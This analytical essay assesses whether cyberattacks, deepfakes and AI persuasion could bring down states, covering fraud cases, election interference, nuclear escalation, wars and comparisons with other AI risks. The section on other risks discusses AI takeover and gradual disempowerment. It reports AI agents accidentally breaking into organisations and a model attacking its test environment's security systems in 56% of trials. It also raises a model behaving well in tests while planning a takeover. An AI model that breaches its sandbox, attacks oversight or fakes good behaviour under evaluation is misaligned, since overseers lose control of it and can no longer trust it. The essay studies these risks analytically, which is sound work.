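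In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering company, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Officials are targets too. Later that year US Senator Ben Cardin took a video call from a fake Ukrainian foreign minister, but he became suspicious of the questions and ended it. In 2025 someone imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians.

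A forger who uses deepfakes this way doesn't need to reach a wide audience, because he has to deceive only one person. The method improves on an older fraud in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers, mostly by email. Americans reported losing $2.9 billion to such fraud in 2023. Because it can work without deepfakes, Arup's loss also depended on a payment process that let a convincing request through. Calling the supposed sender back on a known number would defeat many of these attempts, if people did it even when the request seemed urgent.

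An impersonator could use a deepfake to talk an engineer into giving up access to a power grid or a payment system. This would be more serious than stealing money from a ministry, which would not stop the state from governing. The deepfake would be the first step of a cyberattack, and the harm would depend on whether the attackers could cause lasting damage once inside.

### Whether deepfakes deceive more than other fakes

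*Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 specialists, who gave political deepfake video the highest average threat rating, although its lead over audio could be due to chance. Experiments give less reason to single out video. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger used a professional actor to make new deepfakes of a political scandal. The videos convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that the scandal had happened, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. But false text and audio were about as convincing.

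An earlier experiment used a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* reports that people who saw a deceptive version were no more likely to believe Obama had said it than people who saw a version that revealed the trick. But they were much more likely to be unsure whether he had.

Both experiments used older deepfakes, and newer ones are more realistic. Better technology would make fakes harder to detect, but judging by the 40% figure, people already seem to believe many false stories without video. Forgers have used text for centuries, so deepfakes that are only as persuasive as text would not by themselves give forgers a new way to bring down a state.

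### Persuasion by conversation

AI can also change people's minds without forging anything. The largest study of this is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from AISI and several universities published in Science in December 2025. They had 19 AI models argue for positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

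Across the conditions tested, the conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. These figures are changes in people's average rating, not in the share who switch sides. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o, one of the models, remained a month later.

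Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked much better, but it also made the models less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of their claims were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling one model to invent facts made it no more persuasive. A propagandist may therefore be able to persuade people without deepfakes.

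In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for hours. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. In another test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports effects on behaviour, though donating money is a much smaller step than refusing to obey a government.

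These participants had agreed to take part in a study, and AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* cautions that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long, fact-filled political conversations in ordinary life. The best evidence on that so far is a field experiment whose main finding is its title, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). AI persuasion therefore looks powerful when people are paying attention to it and much weaker otherwise.

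### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI-made ads in the November 2026 midterm elections. Some ads used AI only to replace stock footage, but others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue.

It is too early to say how many votes the ads changed, but the midterms were a test of deepfakes' influence on voters more than of the state's ability to govern. The country held the election and chose a new Congress. However, deepfakes from the campaigns themselves may make voters more willing to believe politicians who call real videos fake.

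### Romania's annulled election

Romania came closer to a constitutional crisis in 2024, though deepfakes played little part. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on November 24 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Romanian intelligence services reported a coordinated TikTok campaign that used about 25,000 accounts and paid influencers, and said it resembled Russian operations elsewhere.

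On December 6 the Constitutional Court annulled the election, two days before the final round and after Romanians abroad had started voting. The sitting president stayed on past the end of his term, then resigned in February 2025 as parliament moved to suspend him. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which the centrist Nicușor Dan won in May.

The case shows that manipulation through real people, fake accounts and a recommendation algorithm can disrupt a constitutional process. But the court, rather than the manipulation itself, stopped the election, and critics objected that it had relied on intelligence that the public could not properly check. Journalists also reported that a mainstream party had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu, which complicated claims of Russian interference.

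A government facing a deepfake days before a vote could have the same problem. If it lets the result stand, the winner may have won because of a forgery, but if it cancels the vote, many citizens will think that officials have stolen it. Romania elected its new president about five months later than planned, but it kept its constitution, and its courts and parliament continued to work.

### Lost trust as the greater danger

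In *A World Without Trust* (2022), Jacquelyn Schneider, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued that policymakers had worried too much about cyberattacks that act like bombs. She thought immediate physical catastrophe unlikely and saw a greater danger in the gradual loss of what sociologists call generalized trust, which lets people rely on strangers and institutions they don't know. Bank customers need it to believe that the numbers on a screen are money, and voters need it to accept a count they did not watch. Without it, people fall back on small groups they know personally.

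Her examples are mostly of hacking, such as the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to panic buying of petrol. Repeated attacks on government records could make people doubt who owns a house or whether officials counted a vote correctly. She wrote that as people depend more on digital systems, the threat to trust "will only become more existential". She recommends resilience, including paper copies of votes and ways to run essential systems by hand.

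The argument identifies a kind of harm that counting broken computers would miss, but it is less convincing about the cause. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to less than 30% by 1980. Most of the long decline happened before the public had the internet, during years that included the Vietnam War and Watergate. Burton and Lain similarly describe the 2007 attacks on Estonia as both a symptom of existing ethnic divisions and something that made them worse.

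Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, are more sceptical that AI will change much. They argue that demand, not supply, limits the spread of misinformation. The internet already contains more false stories than anyone could read, yet most people see few of them because they get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. The people who seek out misinformation tend to distrust institutions or to be strongly partisan. Producing more misinformation, or making it look better, does little to increase the number of such people or the time they have to read it. They also think the success of the liar's dividend depends less on technology than on partisanship and whether people already trust the liar.

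Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted from generative AI did not happen.

Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument about demand for misinformation fits false scandals better than other uses of deepfakes. The Arup employee did not want misinformation, and neither would a soldier who received a convincing false order. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. De Nadal and Jančárik add that demand may already be high in a country like Slovakia, and that a small group of believers can have a large political effect. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. If demand comes from distrust, the states most exposed to deepfakes are those where people already distrust the authorities.

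### What slow erosion would have to do

Low trust alone does not end a constitutional order. Slovakia changed its government peacefully when fewer than one in five people trusted it. Citizens can despise their leaders and still pay taxes, obey the police and wait for the next election. The order fails only if a large group rejects the rules themselves, for example by refusing to accept any election it loses. Someone must also offer an alternative, and enough soldiers, police and officials must follow that person or stand aside.

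The United States met part of this description after its 2020 election. Around a third of Americans came to believe, falsely, that Joe Biden had won through fraud, and on January 6, 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his victory. Congress resumed that evening and finished before dawn. Too few people with the power to act on the false belief had done so. Courts had rejected dozens of lawsuits, state officials had refused to change their results, and the army had stayed out of the dispute.

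Myanmar's army alleged massive fraud in the November 2020 election, which observers had found broadly credible, and seized power on February 1, 2021. It ended the constitutional order without a deepfake and without much public belief in its claim, judging by the huge protests against the coup. The army needed a pretext more than it needed to persuade people. A deepfake might have given it a better one, but the soldiers would still have been the reason the coup succeeded.

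Germany's Weimar Republic is a better example of slow erosion. From its foundation in 1918, nationalists spread the lie that civilians had betrayed an undefeated army, which helped convince many Germans that the republic was illegitimate. The republic ended in 1933, after the Depression had put about six million people out of work and conservative politicians had helped make Adolf Hitler chancellor. Lies can therefore help destroy a constitutional order over many years, but in this case economic ruin and the support of powerful politicians also contributed.

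The Soviet Union lost its authority partly because of true information. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev loosened censorship, and Soviet citizens learned much more about Stalin's crimes. In December 1989 the Soviet parliament acknowledged the secret 1939 agreement in which Stalin and Hitler had divided Eastern Europe, including the Baltic states. Moscow had denied for decades that the agreement existed, and its admission strengthened the Baltic independence movements that helped break up the union two years later.

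## How cyberattacks and deepfakes could start a war or help a conquest

The last way cyberattacks and deepfakes could end a state is by starting a war or helping an invader win one. A nuclear war or a conquest could clearly meet the threshold in the fifth premise, but it is uncertain how much cyberattacks and deepfakes would add to the existing risk of either.

### From an intrusion to a nuclear war

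A nuclear-armed state needs satellites, radars and communication links to detect an attack and order a response. Many of these also serve its non-nuclear forces. James Acton, a nuclear-policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this overlap entanglement. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), he warned that attacks on shared systems during a conventional war could start a nuclear war that neither side intended.

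Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) extends the argument to hacking. One route has four steps:

1. During a crisis or an ordinary war, one nuclear-armed state breaks into another's military networks. It may only want to check whether the other side is preparing its nuclear weapons, or its software may spread by accident from an ordinary network to a nuclear one.
2. The victim finds the intrusion but cannot quickly tell whether it is spying or preparation for an attack. Even if the software can only copy data, the intruder could use the same way in to do damage.
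3. The victim's leaders stop trusting their equipment. If a warning screen goes blank, they don't know whether a part has failed or an enemy has blinded them.
4. Fearing that they will soon be unable to use their nuclear weapons, they move their missiles, issue threats or strike first.

Acton thinks a first strike would more likely be a limited one to frighten the enemy into backing down than an attempt to destroy its whole arsenal. The danger is greatest with states that already worry about losing their weapons, such as China, Russia and Pakistan. The United States is more confident that its weapons would survive, but it might take interference with its early-warning system as a sign that Russia was about to launch. Its published policy at the time allowed for a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

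A state may also misidentify the intruder. In February 1998, as the United States prepared to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, said the government assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Capable open-weight models would let more people cause such a mistake.

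Acton doubts that hackers could permanently disable a country's nuclear forces, because states have several communication systems and could find ways to launch without computers. He thinks an attack would at best work as a "pause button". But a government may act on its fear of such an attack even if that fear is exaggerated. A sophisticated attack might also leave no trace, so a government could suspect one without any evidence.

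#### Why the same fault is more alarming in a crisis

Suppose leaders think there is a probability p that an enemy attack is under way, and then a warning system fails. If such a failure is L times as likely during an attack as at other times, the probability of an attack becomes:

P = L × p / (L × p + 1 − p)

If L is 100 and p is 1 in 100,000, as it might be on a quiet day, P is about 0.1%. If a crisis has already raised p to 5%, the same failure raises P to 84%.

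False alarms happened long before AI. In 1979 an American command centre mistakenly ran a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet computer reported five incoming American missiles. The people on duty waited long enough to discover the mistakes, as War on the Rocks recounts. Operators usually check one source against another, so a hacker who altered the data could make such a mistake harder to discover.

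In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider considers attacks on trust in data the most dangerous kind for this reason. She also points out that the obvious remedy, keeping nuclear and ordinary networks apart, makes accidents less likely but lets an attacker be more certain about what it is hitting. If the nuclear network also depends on a few central hubs, that certainty could tempt an attacker to disable it deliberately.

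### What a deepfake could add

A forged video could mislead a government about an enemy's intentions, or make the public demand retaliation before officials had checked the facts. It would not normally persuade a general that missiles were in the air, because radar and satellites provide better evidence. It would be most dangerous alongside a real cyber intrusion, when leaders already distrusted their usual sources.

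A politician has already made a nuclear threat because of a false story. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fake news report in which his Israeli counterpart threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. He replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the report was false, and nothing further happened. Text alone was enough to fool him, and the two countries were not in a crisis.

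#### India and Pakistan, May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on April 22, 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on May 7 India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir. The two nuclear-armed countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on May 10.

In one widely shared deepfake, Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, seemed to admit that his country had lost two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the pictures to a press conference from December 2024 and concluded that the audio was probably AI-generated. The Times of India and several other outlets reported the admission as news, then changed or removed their stories. Other deepfakes showed Pakistan's prime minister admitting defeat and India's prime minister apologising, according to the Reuters Institute's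 *Truth is the casualty* (2025).

Cruder fakes spread at least as widely. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), a study of posts on X, found that the most popular copy of the Chaudhry video had about 825,000 views. A post falsely claiming that India had destroyed Karachi's port had 2 million, and at least ten Indian news channels repeated the claim. A Pakistani government account got 2.4 million views for a montage that included video game footage. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, identified 437 misleading posts on X, of which only 73 carried a user-written correction.

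Indian officials showed images of their strikes at press conferences, and a government fact-checking unit refuted more than 60 claims, according to Arab News' *No truce in India-Pakistan disinformation war*. General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer, said countering false stories took up 15% of the armed forces' time, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake Narratives Consumed 15% of Army's Time During Operation Sindoor* (2025).

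India's government also ordered X to block about 8,000 accounts, and it blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about a day over an article on Pakistan's claim to have shot down an Indian jet. In June India confirmed it had lost jets. Such censorship can suppress true reports along with fakes, and it gives people a reason to doubt the next official denial. India accused Pakistan's military of using doctored Indian news footage in an official briefing, according to News On AIR's *PIB Fact Check exposes Pakistan’s false claims using doctored Indian news footage* (2025).

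Researchers disagree about how close the fakes came to causing a disaster. In *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Wan (2026) wrote that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly a nuclear one, but he did not identify any decision that a fake had influenced. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that India and Pakistan both tried to limit the escalation, though each sometimes misjudged the other, and that there were fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises. India's army chief later said that Pakistan's military had not raised a nuclear threat in calls between the two countries' operations chiefs, according to The Tribune's *AI-driven fake content risked India-Pakistan nuclear clash* (2026).

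Many of the fakes also told people their own side was winning, which gives a leader little reason to fear an imminent attack. They could still make a war harder to stop, because a public that believes its army has captured Karachi will not want a ceasefire. South Asian Voices makes a similar point about pressure on leaders to refuse compromise. In May 2025, both governments were able to declare victory and stop fighting, with considerable American help.

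### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) noted that nobody had yet observed cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. That changed when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. One Indian state agency counted 1.5 million attempted cyberattacks, of which 150 succeeded. RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan's Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace* concluded that the hacking did not contribute to the military escalation. Some accounts falsely claimed that Pakistani hackers had shut down 70% of India's power grid. In a crisis, governments may need to promptly deny reports of cyberattacks that never happened.

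Data on cyber operations between 2000 and 2016, published by the Cato Institute, show that few were meant to be decisive and give little sign that one attack provoked another. Leaders have sometimes used hacking to avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people and approved a cyberattack on Iranian computers instead, and Iran did not respond with force.

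Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found a possible reason in survey experiments. They described attacks on the United States that had the same effect but used different means, such as hackers or bombs destroying a power plant. Americans were much less willing to retaliate with force when the attackers were hackers.

Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer then directly studied how people behave in nuclear crises, using a wargame with 580 players, published in 2023 as *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. Players who feared that their nuclear systems were vulnerable to hacking did not rush to use their weapons, which is evidence against the last step of Acton's route. But players with secret access to the enemy's nuclear systems were overconfident and attacked those forces more aggressively. Vulnerable players were also more inclined to automate launch decisions or delegate them to lower-ranking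 officers, which makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Players in a game know that nobody will die, so real leaders might be more cautious, or more frightened.

#### Why the calm might not last

Jason Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis accepted most of this evidence but thought it came from a fairly peaceful period. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they argued that hacking reduces tension when both sides want to avoid a war and increases it when they think war is coming.

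A government can lose access to an enemy's computers at any time, because the enemy may fix the flaw that let it in or disconnect the machine. A government that expects to fight therefore has a reason to use its access now, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to go first. Healey and Jervis compare the effect to 1914, when armies' mobilisation timetables pushed governments towards war. They also interpret the Kreps and Schneider survey less hopefully, because an attacker that expects Americans to respond mildly to a destructive cyberattack has less reason to hold back.

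AI could increase this pressure to attack early if it helps defenders find and fix flaws sooner. It could also reduce the pressure by helping attackers quickly find new ways in, so that they lose less by waiting. Which effect is larger depends on how fast defenders fix flaws, and most were slow in 2026.

The crisis between India and Pakistan is some evidence against Healey and Jervis's theory, because it was severe and the reversal they predicted did not happen. But there is no sign that either country had a cyberattack ready that could have disarmed the other. A confrontation between the United States and China would be a better test of the theory.

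### What former officials fear

Axios reporters asked seven former officials and security experts about a major AI-enabled cyberattack for *The Big One*, published in February 2026. The interviewees tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate strike.

Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said that a state that had already broken into American food or water systems could lose control of an AI agent and cause an unintended outage. He said the United States would not necessarily limit its response to cyberspace. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried about AI carrying out attacks, detecting them and advising the people who decide how to respond. Those people might put too much trust in confident-sounding AI advice.

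Others talked about deliberate attacks. Leon Panetta, who had warned of a digital Pearl Harbor more than a decade earlier, now said that AI tools could "paralyze a country". Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack of unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year or five, and named Russia as a possible culprit. Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, expected attackers to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because he saw no sense in their using up their best tools on everything at once. These are informed opinions, but Washington insiders have been predicting such attacks for decades. There is more evidence for Nakasone's scenario than for Hayden's forecast, because AI agents accidentally broke into real organisations later that year.

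#### American and Chinese promises

The United States and China discussed some of these risks in the autumn of 2026. Axios reported that after a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said more broadly that AI should stay "always under human control".

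Keeping a human in charge could stop a machine from launching missiles by itself, but it would not prevent the mistakes Acton and Inglis describe, in which a person makes the decision on bad information. The incident channel could help more, because a government whose agent had escaped could say so before the victim retaliated. But the victim would have to believe it, and a deliberate attacker would say the same thing. The channel also works only if the other government answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

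### Helping an invader

#### Georgia, 2008

When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, hackers flooded Georgian government, news and bank websites with traffic and defaced some of them. The central bank told banks to suspend electronic services for about ten days, and the government moved some of its websites to servers abroad. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, a research group, concluded that civilians carried out the attacks but that the organisers knew about Russia's military plans in advance.

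The cyberattacks made it harder for Georgia to tell the world what was happening. They did little to the Georgian army, which lost in five days to a much larger one. Georgia stayed independent, but it lost its remaining footholds in Abkhazia and South Ossetia.

#### Ukraine since 2022

About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network used by the Ukrainian military and run by the American company Viasat. The attack also cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. A Ukrainian official later said the attack did not hugely affect military communications, because the army relied mainly on wired connections, which still worked.

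Wilde treats the Viasat attack as an exception. Most of Russia's cyberattacks during the war hit civilian services and had few visible links to military operations. He thinks Russia chose these targets partly because they were easier to reach and partly because its generals believed disruption would break civilians' will to fight. But surveys in the United States, Britain and Israel found that such attacks caused more anger than anxiety and did not reduce voters' trust in the state's ability to protect them.

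In December 2023 Russian military hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. The company restored service within days. By attacking, the hackers risked losing long-standing access to the network, which might have been more useful for spying. Wilde found it unclear whether the attack helped Russia's war effort.

#### Why hacking did not decide either war

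Soldiers have to take and hold territory, and hackers can only make that easier. *The Misleading Analogy of Cyberwar* (Watcharaporn, 2026) recounts that the political scientist Erik Gartzke compared a cyberattack to an artillery barrage, which achieves little unless infantry follow. In 2007, for example, Israeli hackers reportedly made Syria's air-defence radars show an empty sky, which was valuable because Israeli aircraft were bombing a suspected nuclear reactor at the time.

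Once a war has started, an invader also has simpler ways to cause disruption than hacking. Hackers cut power to far fewer Ukrainians in 2015 than Russian missiles and drones did in November 2022, when Zelensky said more than 10 million people were without power. Missiles also destroy equipment, so crews cannot restart it by hand.

Ukraine also had unusual advantages. It had years of practice against Russian hackers, land borders with friendly countries, and help from Western governments and technology companies. Its resistance is therefore weaker evidence that a country could hold out if an attacker surprised it and cut it off.

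#### Whether Taiwan could be different

A disruption matters more when it lasts for a larger share of the war. Losing telephones for three days changes little in a war that lasts for years, but Iraq overran Kuwait in about two days in 1990. A government planning such a quick conquest would need the defenders' communications, power and transport to fail together at the right time, but the damage would not have to last. AI helps most with breaking into several systems at once.

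Taiwan is more isolated than Ukraine. It imports more than 95% of its energy, and in 2025 it stored less than two weeks' supply of natural gas. Undersea cables carry nearly all its international internet traffic. In early 2023 ships cut both cables to Taiwan's Matsu islands, and residents had poor connections for about seven weeks. China could combine cyberattacks with a blockade to leave repair crews short of fuel and parts.

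But Taiwan is much harder to overrun than Kuwait. An invasion force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea, and satellites would probably detect the preparations weeks beforehand. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war whom Healey and Jervis quote, asks what happens after the first blow, since the victims would fight back while they repaired their systems. Taiwan's soldiers could still fire missiles at ships during a blackout if they had prepared to operate without central command.

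Cyberattacks on the United States may help China conquer Taiwan more than cyberattacks on Taiwan itself. For a 2023 report, CSIS ran a wargame of a Chinese invasion 24 times. In most versions Taiwan survived with American help, with enormous losses on all sides, but it lost when the United States stayed out. If China used access like Volt Typhoon's to delay that help by a few weeks, the delay could contribute more to a conquest than a blackout in Taipei would. But an attack on the American mainland might also make Americans more determined to fight, as Pearl Harbor did.

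A deepfake announcing Taiwan's surrender would be most likely to work in the first hours of an invasion, before the president could deny it. To prepare for this, the government published a civil defence handbook in 2025 that tells residents that any claim of surrender during an invasion is false. This precaution costs almost nothing, but it could make a genuine ceasefire harder to announce.

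## How the threat compares with other catastrophic risks from AI

Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI worry less about cyberattacks and deepfakes than about biological weapons made with AI's help, a takeover by AI systems, or a gradual loss of human influence. Each of these three could in principle kill far more people than a cyberattack, but the deadliest danger is not necessarily the one most likely to end a state.

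### The other three dangers

AI could give an attacker some of the expert knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a short path to mass death, in which someone develops such a weapon with a capable model's help and releases it. A cyberattack can kill only indirectly, through its effects on equipment and services and through people's reactions.

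An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The fear is that a very capable misaligned system would seek power, because money, computers and protection from being switched off are useful for almost any goal. After a takeover, people could not regain control.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could also lose control without a sudden takeover. Governments and companies currently need people's work, judgement and consent, which gives people leverage over them through strikes and elections. People lose that leverage if AI replaces them. In an earlier version of the idea, which the paper quotes, competition pushes companies to automate until machines run an economy that no longer needs humans, and humanity dies out.

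### Six questions about each danger

| | Cyberattacks and deepfakes | Biological weapons | Takeover by misaligned AI | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How directly does it kill? | Indirectly, through failed services, panic or war | Directly | Directly, if killing people served the system's goals | Slowly, if at all |
| How many could it kill? | Dozens so far; perhaps hundreds of thousands in a long national blackout (disputed) | Millions or more | Everyone | Everyone, in the worst version (disputed) |
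| Can people reverse the harm? | Usually, within days or months | They can end an outbreak but not undo the deaths | Probably not | Perhaps early on (disputed) |
| Can defenders learn from smaller cases? | Yes, from many attacks a year | Partly, from natural outbreaks | Disputed | Partly, if they notice the decline |
| Who can do it? | States, criminals and increasingly individuals | States; perhaps small groups with AI help (disputed) | Nobody has to intend it | Nobody has to intend it |
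| What evidence exists? | Many real attacks, none of which ended a state | Past weapons programmes and attacks, and tests of AI models | Tests and accidents, but no takeover | Mostly theory |

The figures for cyberattacks leave out a nuclear war that a hack or a forgery might set off, which could kill far more people than a blackout.

#### How deadly a long blackout would be

Estimates of deaths in a long national blackout vary widely. At a 2008 congressional hearing, a member of Congress described a novel in which 90% of Americans die within a year of an electromagnetic attack. William Graham, who chaired a government commission on such attacks, thought the figure was in the right range, though he acknowledged that no country of that size had ever lost its infrastructure. An electromagnetic attack might destroy far more equipment than hackers ever have.

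Puerto Rico is a firmer basis for an estimate. In the six months after Hurricane Maria, excess deaths there came to about 0.09% of the population. The same rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths. That figure could be too low, because Puerto Rico had outside help, or too high, because the storm itself caused some of the deaths.

#### Who could make a biological weapon

In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin but is not known to have killed anyone with either. Some people conclude that the main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, which written advice cannot supply. Others expect AI to help with that skill. For this reason, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, treats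 a model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures as a danger sign. In September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that an AI model had suggested a new way to make a biological weapon, but attackers could do great harm with known methods.

A plague can kill a large part of a population without ending the state. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet England and France survived and were fighting each other again within a decade. Smallpox killed the Aztec emperor and many of his soldiers in 1520, and it did more to destroy their state than the Black Death did in England or France because a Spanish army and its local allies were there to take advantage. Disease, like blackouts, therefore seems most dangerous to a state when an invader or rival is nearby.

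#### Whether small failures would give a warning

A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that misuse of AI for hacking or biological weapons was a relatively low-stakes problem when a company ran the model itself, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, since most do limited damage and defenders can study them. It is less convincing for a contagious disease, because the first successful release could spread around the world. The argument does not cover open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

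Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, point out that humanity cannot learn from an existential catastrophe. It might learn from lesser failures beforehand. For example, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models given very hard or impossible hacking tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

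Optimists can cite this as an example of a company learning from an accident and fixing the problem. Pessimists reply that a system that could plan a takeover would have a reason to behave well in tests until it was sure it would succeed. The two sides disagree about whether a dangerous system would fail in small ways first, and good behaviour in a test cannot settle that disagreement.

#### Whether a gradual decline would continue

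*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because AI development depends on chip factories, electricity and investors. If AI badly damaged the economy or set off a war, it could slow its own progress. People would then have more time to regain influence, though they might be in a poor position to do so.

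A gradual loss of human influence could also leave the state intact. A government that got its taxes from AI companies and its security from machines would need its citizens less and be harder for them to overthrow. Humanity could then lose control of its future even if every state survived. By contrast, when the Soviet Union collapsed, the state ended but nearly all its people survived.

### What 272 experts thought

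*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most detailed comparison of AI risks so far. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

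The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, then assuming that both would take practical, affordable precautions.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. These were some of the results:

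| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new precautions | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | At least 5% |

Weapons and cyberattacks also tied with dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. False information came fifth, at 3.44, but that category covers falsehoods that AI spreads by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate category and did not make the top five for severity. But when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, disinformation came third, chosen by 22.1%, and weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%.

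The 21% estimate is for a category that combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and armed robots. The experts did not rate these threats separately, so one who was very worried about engineered diseases but not about hacking would have given the category a high score.

The estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. They cite tournaments in which forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those forecasters were considering much larger disasters, such as the death of 800 million people. The estimates could instead be too low, because the experts answered before Mythos Preview and the Astra models showed how quickly hacking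 skills were improving.

One participant compared AI-enabled cyberattacks to earthquakes, which people cannot stop but can prepare for, and thought that big cyberattacks were "likely recoverable if we prepare". The same expert thought that cyberattacks already did more than enough damage each year to count as catastrophic. These opinions are compatible because the study's definition of a catastrophe includes losses from which a society can recover. However, the expert gave the financial threshold for a catastrophe as $20 billion, so participants may not all have been using the same scale.

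Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its potential. They classify cyberattacks that cripple a nation's infrastructure, and disinformation that makes democratic institutions fail, as catastrophic. But harm confined to one country could meet their threshold only in India or China, the only countries with more than a tenth of the world's people.

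### How a loss in dollars becomes a catastrophe

The American economy produces $100 billion of goods and services in a little over a day. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so it would have counted as catastrophic in the Delphi study, but it did not threaten the existence of the United States.

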